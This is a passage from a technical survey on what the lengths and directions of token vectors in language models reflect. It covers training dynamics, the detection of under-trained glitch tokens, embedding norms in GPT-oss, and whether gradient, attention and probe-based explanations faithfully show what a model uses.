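If the theory doesn't predict the lengths of the vectors in a model's two tables, we have to measure them to find out what they reflect. Luisto calculated the lengths of the input vectors in 13 older models. The average was 1.3 in one version of BERT, 4.0 in the smallest GPT-2 and 522 in the smallest T5, so a length can't be interpreted unless we know which model it comes from. Within each model the lengths were fairly uniform, with a standard deviation of 8 to 16 percent of the average. In Schakel and Wilson's physics abstracts, by contrast, the vector for "june" was four times as long as the vector for "the".

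Lopardo and colleagues plotted the norms of token vectors against token frequency in two OLMo models with about a billion parameters, one with separate input and output tables and one with a single tied table. After 10,000 training steps, or 20 billion tokens, the norms in the separate input table had hardly moved from their starting values and were still close together, at around 0.8 to 1.0. In the separate output table, norms rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text and then fell for the most frequent tokens. The tied table had the same pattern as the output table.

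The difference comes from the uneven updates that Press and Wolf described, which reach every output row at each step but few input rows. If the hidden vector is $h$ and the actual next token is $y$, each output row changes as follows:

$$v_k \leftarrow v_k - \eta\,\big(p(k) - [k = y]\big)\,h,$$

where $[k = y]$ is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all others. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.2, that token's row moves toward $h$ by 0.8 times $h$, scaled by the step size $\eta$. A wrong token with a probability of 0.001 moves away from $h$ by a thousandth of $h$, scaled the same way.

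Corrections to an input row are rarer than corrections to an output row, and they have to pass back through every layer first. By step 20,000, the average cosine between a token's vector and its random starting vector was 0.56 in OLMo's separate output table and 0.87 in the input table. Much of the input table was therefore left over from its random start.

In a tied table, corrections from the input side and the output side change the same row. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo model from scratch and measured the two separately for the first 1,000 steps. The output side supplied about 70 percent of the total, which explains why a tied table ends up resembling an output table.

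Lopardo and colleagues also tested the explanation by multiplying the input-side corrections by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied table's average cosine with the separate input table, after the best alignment, rose from 0.216 to 0.222. Its cosine with the output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the direction the explanation predicts, but they are small, and each setting had only one training run.

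The rise and fall of the output norms resembles the curve that Schakel and Wilson found for word2vec, and similar causes could produce it. When a token is often the right answer, training repeatedly pulls its row toward hidden vectors, which lengthens the row. But a token like "the" follows so many different contexts that the pulls partly cancel. The softmax must also account for how common a token is, which SGNS handles with a separate factor. These effects push the norm in different directions, so it isn't a simple measure of frequency or informativeness.

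### How much a token's vector moves

A separate line of work links frequency to how much a token's vector changes during training, which is easy to confuse with its length. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, compared saved copies of a model's input table from different points in training. For each token, they calculated the average position of its vector across these copies, leaving out the earliest part of training. They then measured the vector's average distance from that position:

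$$d_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_i^{(k)} - \mu_i|,$$

where $w_i^{(k)}$ is token $i$'s vector in copy $k$ and $\mu_i$ is the average of its $K$ vectors.

The correlation between this distance and the logarithm of the token's frequency was about -0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, which predict the next token, so the vectors of frequent tokens moved less. In EuroBERT, which fills in hidden tokens, the correlation was about -0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from EuroBERT's training method, which hides half of the tokens, or from its more even mix of languages. They treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect, but the larger model's correlation has the opposite sign from the one they predicted.

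Bernas and colleagues link the smaller movement of frequent tokens to shorter vectors, citing the word2vec results of Oyama and colleagues. Their own correlation doesn't include vector length, so it doesn't test this link. In the early OLMo model, the lengths of the input vectors were also too similar for frequency to have affected them much.

They describe the movement as random variation around a settled position. But the distance ignores the order of the copies. A vector that moves steadily along a line through the positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an average distance of 1.2 from the centre, the same as a vector that visits those positions in random order. A rare token could therefore have a large $d_i$ because training hasn't finished moving its vector to a settled position.

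### Tokens that training hardly touched

The clearest use of token norms is to find tokens that were almost absent from the training text. A company usually builds a model's vocabulary before training the model, often from a different collection of text, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which can make some models produce nonsense. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to such "glitch tokens" in 2023.

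In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) reasoned from how training works that, in a separate input table, the row of a token that never occurs gets no corrections. The row either keeps its starting value, which is typically small, or shrinks because of weight decay, a common setting that multiplies every number by slightly less than 1 at each step. If each step shrinks a row by 0.003 percent, for example, 100,000 steps reduce it to about 5 percent of its original length. A very short input vector is therefore a sign that the token did not occur in training.

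Finding unused tokens in the output table requires a different test. A token that never occurs is never the correct next token, so every training step pushes its row away from the current hidden vector. All unused tokens get similar pushes, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, then look for other rows with a high cosine similarity to that average. They use this test for models with tied tables, where these pushes also change the input vectors.

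To check the results, they prompted each model to repeat a token several times and counted the token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent. They tested the 2 percent of tokens with the most suspicious vectors. These are some of the results:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
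| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

GPT-2 and GPT-J split text into tokens in the same way but learned from different text, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX and OLMo also split text in the same way, but GPT-NeoX learned from the collection its vocabulary came from and has far fewer under-trained tokens than OLMo. The same string can have a normal vector in one model and an abnormal one in another, which suggests that the abnormality comes from the training text and not from the string.

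OLMo's training text is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the vectors with actual token counts. The input norm and the measures from the output table all correlated strongly with these counts, from the rarest tokens to the most common. They used a later version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters, trained on far more than the 20 billion tokens in Lopardo and colleagues' plot. Input norms can thus be almost unrelated to frequency early in training and closely related to it later.

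Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on nearly all of OLMo's tokens. They confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were in the 2 percent with the most suspicious vectors. But most of the tokens in that 2 percent passed the test, so an unusual vector is a reason to check a token but doesn't prove that the model will mishandle it.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *GlitchMiner* that tests based on fixed patterns in the vectors don't work equally well for every type of model. Their method looks for tokens that make the model's next prediction very uncertain. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it picked were glitch tokens, about 10 percent more than the best earlier methods found. An improvement this small suggests that the vectors alone reveal many glitch tokens, though not all.

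A vector can be short for different reasons in word2vec and in a language model. The word2vec vector for "the" is short because the word appears in such varied contexts, while a reserved token's input vector in a language model is short because the token was never used in training. We therefore can't tell from the norm alone whether a token is widely used or under-trained.

### The norms in GPT-oss

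OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-oss models in 2025 but not their training text. The norms of their input vectors cover a much wider range than those in the models Luisto measured. About 936 of the roughly 201,000 tokens form a separate group with norms of around 2. They are mostly reserved tokens and single bytes that never occur in valid text. Among English tokens, the longest vectors belong to " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7), "ocode" (235.1) and "The" (233.2).

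The low group fits Land and Bartolo's account. The high group is harder to explain. Some of its tokens are very common, and others are typical of step-by-step reasoning about code. Late training on coding problems might have lengthened their vectors. Testing this would require a copy of the model from before that stage, but OpenAI has released only the final version.

Some unusual tokens also have long vectors, including strings from Chinese gambling and adult websites, with norms of around 200. This may mean that the training text contained these strings, because a token that never occurs should stay in the low-norm group. But long vectors are poor evidence that the model learned what the tokens mean. The larger GPT-oss model had four attempts at identifying and translating each of 49 Chinese tokens with long vectors. It was correct every time on 10 of them and failed every time on 26.

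A correct translation is better evidence that a string was in the training text. The model receives a token as a single number, without the characters that spell it, so it is unlikely to translate the token correctly unless it learned about it in training. The GPT models also tended to give more correct answers for tokens with more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site (a rank correlation of 0.448). These strings may have come from GitHub, or they may be more common across the internet.

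There is also a dispute about whether weight decay explains the low group. If it does, and if we knew the strength of the decay and the starting norm, we could estimate how many steps the training took. After $n$ steps, a row with a starting norm of $r_0$ would have the norm

$$r_n = r_0\,(1 - \eta\lambda)^n,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. The objection is that this works only if OpenAI applied weight decay to the input table and kept that table separate from the output table.

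A measurement of the output table answers the second part of the objection. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, reports that the largest singular value of the output table in the larger GPT-oss model is 21.76. This value is the greatest length that a vector of length 1 can have after being multiplied by the table. No row can be longer, because multiplying the table by a vector of length 1 in the row's direction gives a vector that has the row's length as one of its entries. The vectors with norms above 200 therefore can't be rows of the output table, so the two tables must be separate.

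The first part of the objection still stands. With 2,880 entries per vector, a norm of 2 corresponds to a typical entry of about 0.04. That could be a random starting value that never changed or what remains of a larger one after decay, and we can't determine which from the final weights alone.

### Directions in the output table

Miyashita's main aim was to interpret directions. He applied singular value decomposition to the output tables of three models, which rewrites a table as a sum of patterns, much like the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table described earlier. The score of token $k$ becomes

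$$v_k \cdot h = \sum_i s_i\,U_{ki}\,(a_i \cdot h),$$

where $a_i$ is a direction in the space of hidden vectors, $s_i$ is its singular value, and $U_{ki}$ measures how strongly token $k$ responds to it. For each of the first 30 directions, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens with the highest $U_{ki}$ and calculated the average cosine between their output vectors.

| Model | Two largest singular values | Highest average cosine | Tokens in that list |
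|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss, larger version | 21.76 and 11.44 | 0.30 | punctuation and words like "the" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 and 107.16 | 0.88 | English words in pre-1800 spelling |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 and 22.88 | about 0.65 | Korean characters |

Many of the lists have an obvious theme. In GPT-oss, one contains programming words such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", and another contains only numbers. One list in Gemma has adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably". Others are harder to interpret, such as a GPT-oss list that combines "auditor" with "vamp" and "sabot". The themes are based on a mixture of meaning, grammar and script. Miyashita points out that the Korean characters share a writing system rather than a meaning.

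These lists support the idea that directions in an output table reflect how the model uses tokens. But reversing the signs of both $a_i$ and the matching column of $U$ leaves the table unchanged, so which end of a direction has the "highest" tokens is arbitrary, and Miyashita lists only one end. He also doesn't subtract the average output vector first, so if the rows share a strong common direction, the first pattern will mostly describe that direction.

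The patterns also depend on the scale of each entry, which the last normalisation layer leaves partly arbitrary, as explained earlier. Rescaling an entry changes the singular values and can change which tokens appear in a list, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

Miyashita goes further and takes the old spellings in Gemma, such as "itfelf" for "itself" (the "f" stands for the long s of old printing), as a sign that its training text contains a large amount of early printed English. Land and Bartolo's account suggests that the tokens may instead be rare in the training text, in which case training would push their output vectors in similar directions and give them high cosines to each other. A large singular value doesn't rule this out, because its square is the sum of the squares of all the rows' components along the corresponding direction. For example, 3,000 rare tokens with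 vectors of length 1 in the same direction would produce a singular value of at least about 55. Counting the tokens in Gemma's training text would settle the question, but Google hasn't released that text.

Later training can also change the directions. In Gemma, the lists were almost the same before and after the model was trained to follow instructions. In Qwen, the lists for some directions contained only punctuation and brackets before this training but had words from Turkish, Korean and English afterwards.

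Miyashita also uses the decomposition to look for glitch tokens. His score for a token is $\sum_i s_i |U_{ki}|$, the sum of the sizes of its output vector's coordinates along all the directions. A vector of length 1 scores 1 if it lies along a single direction and 10 if it is spread evenly over 100 of them. A low score therefore means that a vector is short, or that it is concentrated in a few directions, as Land and Bartolo expect for untrained tokens.

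In GPT-oss, the average output score is 9.95. Reserved tokens score about 0.63, and a group of Chinese lottery and gambling strings scores about 0.87. Yet strings of this kind have some of the longest vectors in the input table. A reader would therefore conclude that training had affected these tokens strongly from the input norms alone, but hardly at all from the output scores alone. The reason for this mismatch is unclear.

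### Models with a frozen input table

A more radical test removes meaning from the input vectors altogether. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes language models whose input vectors represent only what the characters look like and stay fixed during training. Tokens that look alike would tend to have vectors that are close together, whatever the tokens mean. The paper reports that the models still learned "rich linguistic and logical abstraction".

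This is possible because the input table only has to let the later layers tell tokens apart. If there are three tokens, with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the first layer can turn them into any three vectors with one matrix multiplication. A real vocabulary has far more tokens than a vector has entries, so one multiplication isn't enough to give every token an arbitrary new vector, but several layers with non-linear steps between them can do much more. The layers can also use the surrounding tokens.

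The paper concludes that meaning in a language model "is not a property of the embedding matrix" but emerges from the model's layers. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a model can work without meaningful lengths or directions in its input table. It doesn't show that trainable tables contain no meaning. Park and colleagues, for example, found a direction in LLaMA-2's output table that separates French from Spanish text.

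Ordinary models can also learn a lot before their input vectors change much. OLMo's input vectors were still close to their random starting values after 20,000 steps, so the angles between them were probably still largely random, even if the rest of the model had learned a lot about the words.

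## Whether explanations built on lengths and directions show what a model uses

A language model can work with input vectors whose angles mean little, and a vector can contain information that the model never uses. In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged researchers to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which merely convince people. They argued against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, because people don't know how the model reached its output. For example, an explanation of a negative film rating that lists the words "awful" and "boring" is plausible, but the classifier may have reacted to something else in the review.

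On this demanding view, a pattern in a model's vectors explains an output only if the output would have been different without it.

### What a vector contains and what a model uses

Suppose every place name has a vector with two entries, and a classifier's score is twice the first entry. If the second entry equals the place's latitude, anyone can read the latitude from the vector, but the classifier doesn't use it.

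To find out what a vector contains, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from the vector's entries. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on hidden vectors from Llama-2 and reported in 2024 that the probes could predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. Gurnee and Tegmark called these abilities "the basic ingredients of a world model".

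Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained the same kind of probe on ordinary word vectors from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, using Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and tested the probes on names left out of training. The probes accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57 percent of the variation in year of death.

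GloVe vectors contain information about where places are because places in the same region occur near similar words. GloVe has no component that works out location. Names of eastern places had higher cosines with British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places had higher cosines with "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can add up many weak tendencies like these, so its success alone can't show that a model uses the property it predicts, or even represents that property as anything more than word associations.

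Llama-2 still did better than the word vectors. The table compares several kinds of vectors on the same test items. An "entity vector" is a fixed vector for one Wikipedia article, so it separates places or people that share a name. The first two columns of numbers give the share of variation explained (R-squared), and the coordinates column lists latitude, then longitude.

| Vectors | Coordinates | Year of death | Median error, places | Median error, deaths |
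|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.54 | 3,480 km | 175 years |
| Wikipedia entity vector | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.74 | 1,192 km | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.82 | 758 km | 84 years |

Much of Llama-2's lead over GloVe comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's true country would give an R-squared of at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.36 for Llama-2 and 0.07 for GloVe, so Llama-2 contains some finer detail. The entity vectors have an unfair advantage, because they come with the right place or person already identified and Wikipedia is also the source of the lists. Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and newer models may contain more precise maps.

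Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's hidden vectors everything that a linear formula could predict from the word vectors. The probe's R-squared for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing an equal amount of variation in random directions hardly changed it. Most of the information the probe reads therefore overlaps with simple word associations. Barenholtz points out that the comparison doesn't address whether a model uses the information a probe can read.

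Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy reported in 2021 that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, so finding a property in a model's vectors doesn't show that the model uses it. Much of the information about these properties came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with rather than from training on the task.

### A classifier that we can explain exactly

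For one kind of model, length and direction give an exact account of the output. The model averages the word vectors of a document and applies logistic regression. If the document has $N$ words with vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$, its score before conversion to a probability (its logit) is

$$\lambda = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j,$$

where $\beta$ is the class direction, a vector that training chooses, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The contribution of word $j$ is

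$$\frac{\beta \cdot w_j}{N} = \frac{|\beta|}{N}\,|w_j|\cos(\beta, w_j).$$

Since $|\beta|/N$ is the same for every word in the document, a word's contribution depends only on its norm times its cosine with the class direction. Suppose the class direction is (2, 0). A word with the long vector (0, 5) contributes nothing, because it is at right angles to the class direction, while a word with the short vector (1, 0) contributes $2/N$. Ranking these words by length would put them in the wrong order. Ranking by cosine alone can also miss differences, since (1, 0) and (3, 0) have the same cosine but the second contributes three times as much.

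Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, turned this into a method for explaining predictions. They run each word through the trained classifier as if it were a whole document. The logit of word $j$ is $\lambda_j = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot w_j$, and the average of these logits is exactly the document's logit. The method needs no second model and can score any word that has a vector, even one absent from the classifier's training examples.

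For example, let $\beta = (2, 0)$ and $\beta_0 = -1$, and take a document with the three word vectors (0, 5), (1, 0) and (3, 0). Their logits are -1, 1 and 5, which average 1.67 and give the document a probability of 0.84. The equality holds only for logits, since the words' separate probabilities (0.27, 0.73 and 0.99) average 0.66. The first word's probability of 0.27 also looks like evidence against the class, but it comes entirely from the constant $\beta_0$, because the word's vector adds nothing to its logit.

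Even here, a word's contribution differs from the effect of deleting it. If we delete (0, 5), the average of the remaining vectors is (2, 0) and the logit rises from 1.67 to 3, because the word pointed in an irrelevant direction and diluted the other words' contributions. If we delete (1, 0) instead, the logit rises to 2, although that word's contribution was positive. In general, deleting word $j$ changes the logit by $(\lambda - \lambda_j)/(N-1)$, so deletion lowers the logit only if the word's own logit is above the document's average. Replacing a word with a vector of zeros, while still counting it in $N$, removes exactly its contribution.

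Dvořáčková and colleagues tested their method on abstracts of biomedical papers, using a classifier that predicts whether a paper will be cited more often than the median. They ranked words by importance, deleted the top ten one after another, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. A larger area under the resulting curve means that the classifier depends more on the top-ranked words.

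| Ranking method | Area |
|---|---|
| Single-word scores | 0.50 |
| LIME, averaged over documents | 0.48 |
| SHAP | 0.33 |
| Decision tree trained to imitate the classifier | 0.27 |
| LIME, another way of combining documents | 0.26 |
| Random words | 0 |

LIME and SHAP are general methods that estimate each word's importance by changing the input and observing the output. Single-word scores are only slightly ahead of the better version of LIME, so their main advantage is that they are exact and easy to compute. A model can imitate another's predictions without relying on the same words. The decision tree's outputs closely matched the classifier's (an R-squared of 0.89), but deleting the words the tree ranked highest had much less effect.

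A classifier's predictions can also be wrong even when the explanation of them is exact. In one test, Dvořáčková and colleagues trained the classifier on papers from before the pandemic and applied it to papers from 2020. It separated highly cited from rarely cited papers no better than chance, though the word scores would still have explained its predictions exactly.

### What a transformer does with length

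The exact account does not hold in a large language model, because the layers between the input and the output are not linear. Length is a particular problem because most current models normalise the hidden vector $x$ before each main step of computation, for example by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. Multiplying $x$ by 10 leaves the result almost unchanged, so the input to the next step barely depends on the length of $x$.

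The length survives along another path. Each step adds its result to the original vector instead of replacing it:

$$x \leftarrow x + f(\mathrm{norm}(x)).$$

The running total is called the residual stream. Suppose a token's vector is (2, 0) and the first step adds (0, 2). The total is (2, 2), which points 45 degrees away from the original vector. If the token's vector were (20, 0), it would be the same after normalisation, so the step would still add (0, 2). The total would then be (20, 2), about 6 degrees from the original. Later layers therefore turn a longer token vector less.

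This matters for interpreting the large vector lengths in GPT-oss, which normalises vectors in this way. Adding a vector of length 2 at right angles would turn a reserved token's vector of length 2 by 45 degrees, but would turn the vector for " accordingly" (length 247) by less than half a degree. A vector's length could therefore affect the model's output without showing how informative the token is. BERT instead adds a vector for the token's position to the token's own vector and normalises the sum before the first layer. The longer the token's own vector, the more the sum reflects the word rather than its position.

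Length matters again inside attention, the step in which a token collects information from other tokens. For token $i$, attention calculates a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every token $j$ and adds up transformed vectors:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j).$$

Goro Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the vector token $j$ adds has length $\alpha_{ij}\,|f(x_j)|$, which is the attention weight times the length of the token's transformed vector. Researchers used to judge a token's importance to the model by its weight alone. But a token with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 3 adds one of length 0.3, more than three times as long.

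Earlier studies of BERT had found large attention weights on punctuation and on the marker that separates two pieces of text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors of these tokens were very short, so the tokens added little despite their weights. Frequent, less informative words also had short transformed vectors, which reduced their contribution. In a translation model, the corrected measure matched words with their translations better than the attention weights alone did.

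The vectors in this analysis are transformed hidden vectors, whose lengths can differ greatly from those in the input table. Length alone also doesn't determine how much a vector contributes, because two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel out when added. In a 2021 follow-up, the same group included the residual stream and normalisation in its analysis of BERT and similar models. The group found that mixing between tokens affected the hidden vectors less than previous studies had assumed, since much of each vector came from the token's own previous state.

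### Gradients and what they measure

Gradients are another common basis for attributions. The gradient of a score $F$ with respect to a word vector $w$ is a vector that gives, for each entry of $w$, how fast the score would change if that entry changed slightly. The norm of the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to the word's vector. It is easy to confuse with the norm of the word vector itself, which is fixed for each word in the table.

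In the averaged-vector classifier, the gradient of the logit is $\beta/N$ for every word in the document. The gradient norms are therefore all equal and can't distinguish a decisive word from an irrelevant one. Multiplying the gradient by the word vector ("gradient times input") gives $\beta \cdot w_j/N$, which is the word's exact contribution.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) made this distinction in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, an early study of neural text classifiers. One method they tested squares the slopes to measure sensitivity. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to how much each input contributed. In a linear classifier, an input of 0.5 with a weight of -2 contributes -1 to the score, but its squared slope is 4. The squared slope doesn't show the sign of the contribution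 or the size of the input. Arras and colleagues deleted words in order of importance, as ranked by each method, and reported that relevance propagation identified the important words better.

Arras and colleagues also compared a neural network with a linear classifier based on word counts. Both sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with about 80 percent accuracy. For the medical topic, the linear classifier gave large scores to "the", "is" and "of", while the neural network highlighted words such as "symptoms" and "treatments". The researchers concluded that the neural network was easier for people to understand, which is a judgement about plausibility. An explanation that lists "the" may look odd, but it is faithful if the linear classifier's score depends on that word.

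Gradient norms look uninformative in an example from *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023), where the ten words with the largest norms in a negative review of a Steven Seagal film were neutral. Melamed and Caruana argue that large gradients often point in directions in which real texts hardly vary, and that these gradients depend mostly on a network's random starting values. Their method trains several networks on the same data, discards words with large gradient norms, and keeps the words whose gradients point in similar directions in all the networks. It picked out phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot".

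These words make a more convincing explanation, but that could be because they match what a reader expects of a bad review. The comparison doesn't show that the classifier depends on them. Deleting each method's words and running the classifier again would test this directly.

Gradient times input is exact for a linear model but can fail badly when a model normalises its inputs. If the score $F$ depends only on the direction of a word's vector $w$, lengthening $w$ doesn't change $F$, so $w \cdot \nabla F = 0$. For example, let $w = (3, 4)$ and let $F$ be the first entry of $w/|w|$, which is 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, -0.096), and its dot product with $w$ is $0.384 - 0.384 = 0$. Gradient times input therefore assigns the word a contribution of zero, even though the word determines the entire score. Transformers only partly remove length, so the method usually doesn't fail this completely.

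Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to avoid relying on the slope at a single point. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline vector $b$ to the actual vector $w$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{attribution} = (w - b) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(b + t(w - b)\big)\,dt.$$

For a smooth score, the attribution equals $F(w) - F(b)$, so it measures how much the word's score differs from the baseline's. With the score from the last example, a baseline of (0, 5) has a score of 0 and gives the word an attribution of 0.6. A baseline of (5, 0) has a score of 1 and gives the same word an attribution of -0.4, which is also correct because it measures the difference from another baseline.

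A vector of zeros is a popular baseline, but it can cause errors when a model normalises its vectors. On the way from zero to (3, 4), the score jumps to 0.6 almost immediately and then stays there. A program that evaluates the gradient at 50 evenly spaced points can miss the jump and report an attribution near zero. Checking whether the attributions add up to $F(w) - F(b)$ reveals this error, but not whether the baseline was a sensible choice. In a linear model, using the average word vector as the baseline gives $\beta \cdot (w_j - \bar{w})/N$, which can have the opposite sign to the contribution measured from zero.

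### Explaining a similarity score

Some similarity scores are easier to explain than predictions. If a system represents each text by the sum or average of its word vectors, the cosine between two texts splits exactly into contributions from pairs of words. With $A = \sum_i w_i$ and $B = \sum_j w'_j$,

$$\cos(A, B) = \sum_{i,j} \frac{|w_i|\,|w'_j|\cos(w_i, w'_j)}{|A|\,|B|}.$$

Suppose one text has the word vectors (4, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (3, 0) and (0, -1). The cosine between the texts' summed vectors is 0.84. The two long vectors contribute 0.92, and the two short ones, which point in opposite directions, contribute -0.08. If we first scale every word vector to length 1, the two contributions cancel and the cosine is 0. This is why scaling the vectors to length 1 changed the sentence scores in the tests that led to Word Rotator's Distance. Splitting the cosine over readable axes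 instead of word pairs would be just as exact.

Contrastive learning trains a sentence encoder to move the vectors of matching sentences together and those of other sentences apart. In 2023, Hiroto Kurita and colleagues found that this training gives informative words more weight. They used integrated gradients and SHAP to estimate each word's contribution to the sentence vector, and training strengthened the link between that contribution and the word's information gain. They also gave a theoretical argument for the link. The measured result is subject to the weaknesses of attribution methods, including their dependence on the choice of baseline, although agreement between two different methods makes it more credible.

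Wada and colleagues found a similar shift in the fixed word vectors they trained to reproduce a large network's similarity scores. They measured the average vector length for each part of speech among the 10,000 most frequent words of a standard English corpus. The vectors of articles, prepositions and numerals became much shorter during the procedure relative to those of proper nouns, which were always the longest. The rank correlation between a word's vector length and its frequency rank rose from 0.39 to 0.43 and then 0.49, so the vectors of frequent words became relatively shorter, but frequency still accounts for only part of the pattern.

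Average performance on a large set of English tests rose over the same steps, from 44.2 to 49.9 and then 52.0. The procedure changed directions as well as lengths, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the new lengths. It deleted a few dominant directions, including one that correlated with human ratings of email formality (-0.63). A cleaner test would restore the old lengths, keep the new directions, and measure how far the scores fall.

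Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, directly varied the use of length in search engines that compare a query vector $q$ with document vectors $d$. The dot product is $|q|\,|d|\cos(q, d)$. The query's length multiplies every document's score equally, so it can't change their order, but a document's length can. Suppose document A has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, and document B has length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.6. With a query of length 1, the dot products are 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, so the dot product ranks B first, while the cosine ranks A first.

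Feng and Watanabe trained each model in four ways, removing both lengths, either one, or neither. The scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results. BEIR is a varied collection of search tests, and BRIGHT contains queries that require reasoning.

| Model and test | Cosine | Dot product | Keep only document length | Keep only query length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
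| Contriever, BEIR | 41.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| Contriever, BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| RetroMAE, BEIR | 38.3 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| RetroMAE, BRIGHT | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, BEIR | 44.8 | 13.4 | 21.1 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, BRIGHT | 11.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 13.5 |

Keeping the length of one vector helped the two models that had already been trained for search or a similar purpose. With Qwen3, a general language model, keeping the document vector's length made performance much worse, even with 503,000 training examples. Length is therefore useful only if the model has learned to encode useful information in it.

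The length of a query's vector never changes how documents are ranked, but it can improve results because it affects training. A longer query vector widens the gaps between documents' scores, which changes how much each training example moves the vectors. Models trained with query length had better directions, and they beat cosine-trained models by 1.6 to 3.3 points even when Feng and Watanabe ranked the documents by cosine alone.

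On sentence similarity, the cosine and the dot product performed almost equally well. Their respective correlations with human ratings were 0.788 and 0.784 for Contriever, and 0.749 and 0.750 for RetroMAE. Keeping the length of only one sentence's vector lowered the correlations to between 0.31 and 0.41. Feng and Watanabe attribute the difference to symmetry, since swapping two sentences shouldn't change how similar they are, while a query and a document have different roles. All these vectors represent whole texts, so the results don't show that the length of a word's vector reflects how informative the word is. Feng and Watanabe suggest that the length of a document's vector may reflect the document's specificity or density of information, but they measured only its relation to relevance.

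### Explaining a vector by its nearest words

Hidden vectors have no names, so researchers often describe one by listing the words closest to it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods* to explain a neural network that classified film reviews and news stories. They used gradient times activation to choose the hidden locations that contributed most to a decision. For each location, they searched for artificial input vectors that would produce a similar response, averaged them, and listed the words whose vectors had the highest cosines with the average.

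The approach assumes that words with nearby vectors have similar meanings. But a cosine counts every direction equally, while a classifier may depend on just one. Suppose a sentiment classifier's score is the second entry of a word's vector, and the vectors are (3, 1) for "good", (3, -1) for "bad" and (0.5, 1) for "superb". "Good" has a cosine of 0.80 with "bad" and 0.71 with "superb", so "bad" is its nearest word. But the classifier gives "good" and "superb" the same score and "bad" the opposite one. Antonyms have similar word2vec-type vectors, so this is a realistic danger for sentiment.

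Some of the readability also comes from the procedure. To obtain a clear meaning, Yuan and colleagues used a search that favored input vectors similar to each other. If a hidden location responds to a combination of unlike words, such as "not" followed by "good", this preference makes that combination harder to find. A nearest-word list also always contains words, even if the vector is far from all of them. The lists can change with the training sample, so a single list is weak evidence.

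Nearest words are a better guide when the model itself computes the comparison. Apart from any added constants, the tokens whose output vectors have the highest dot products with a language model's final hidden vector are its most likely next tokens, so listing them is faithful by definition. Ranking by cosine instead would ignore the output vectors' lengths, which affect the model's predictions. Applying the output vectors to hidden vectors from earlier layers is less reliable, because later layers can still change what those hidden vectors contribute.

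### Testing explanations by changing the model

An explanation is a claim about what would happen if something were different, so the best way to test it is to make the change it describes and check the result.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
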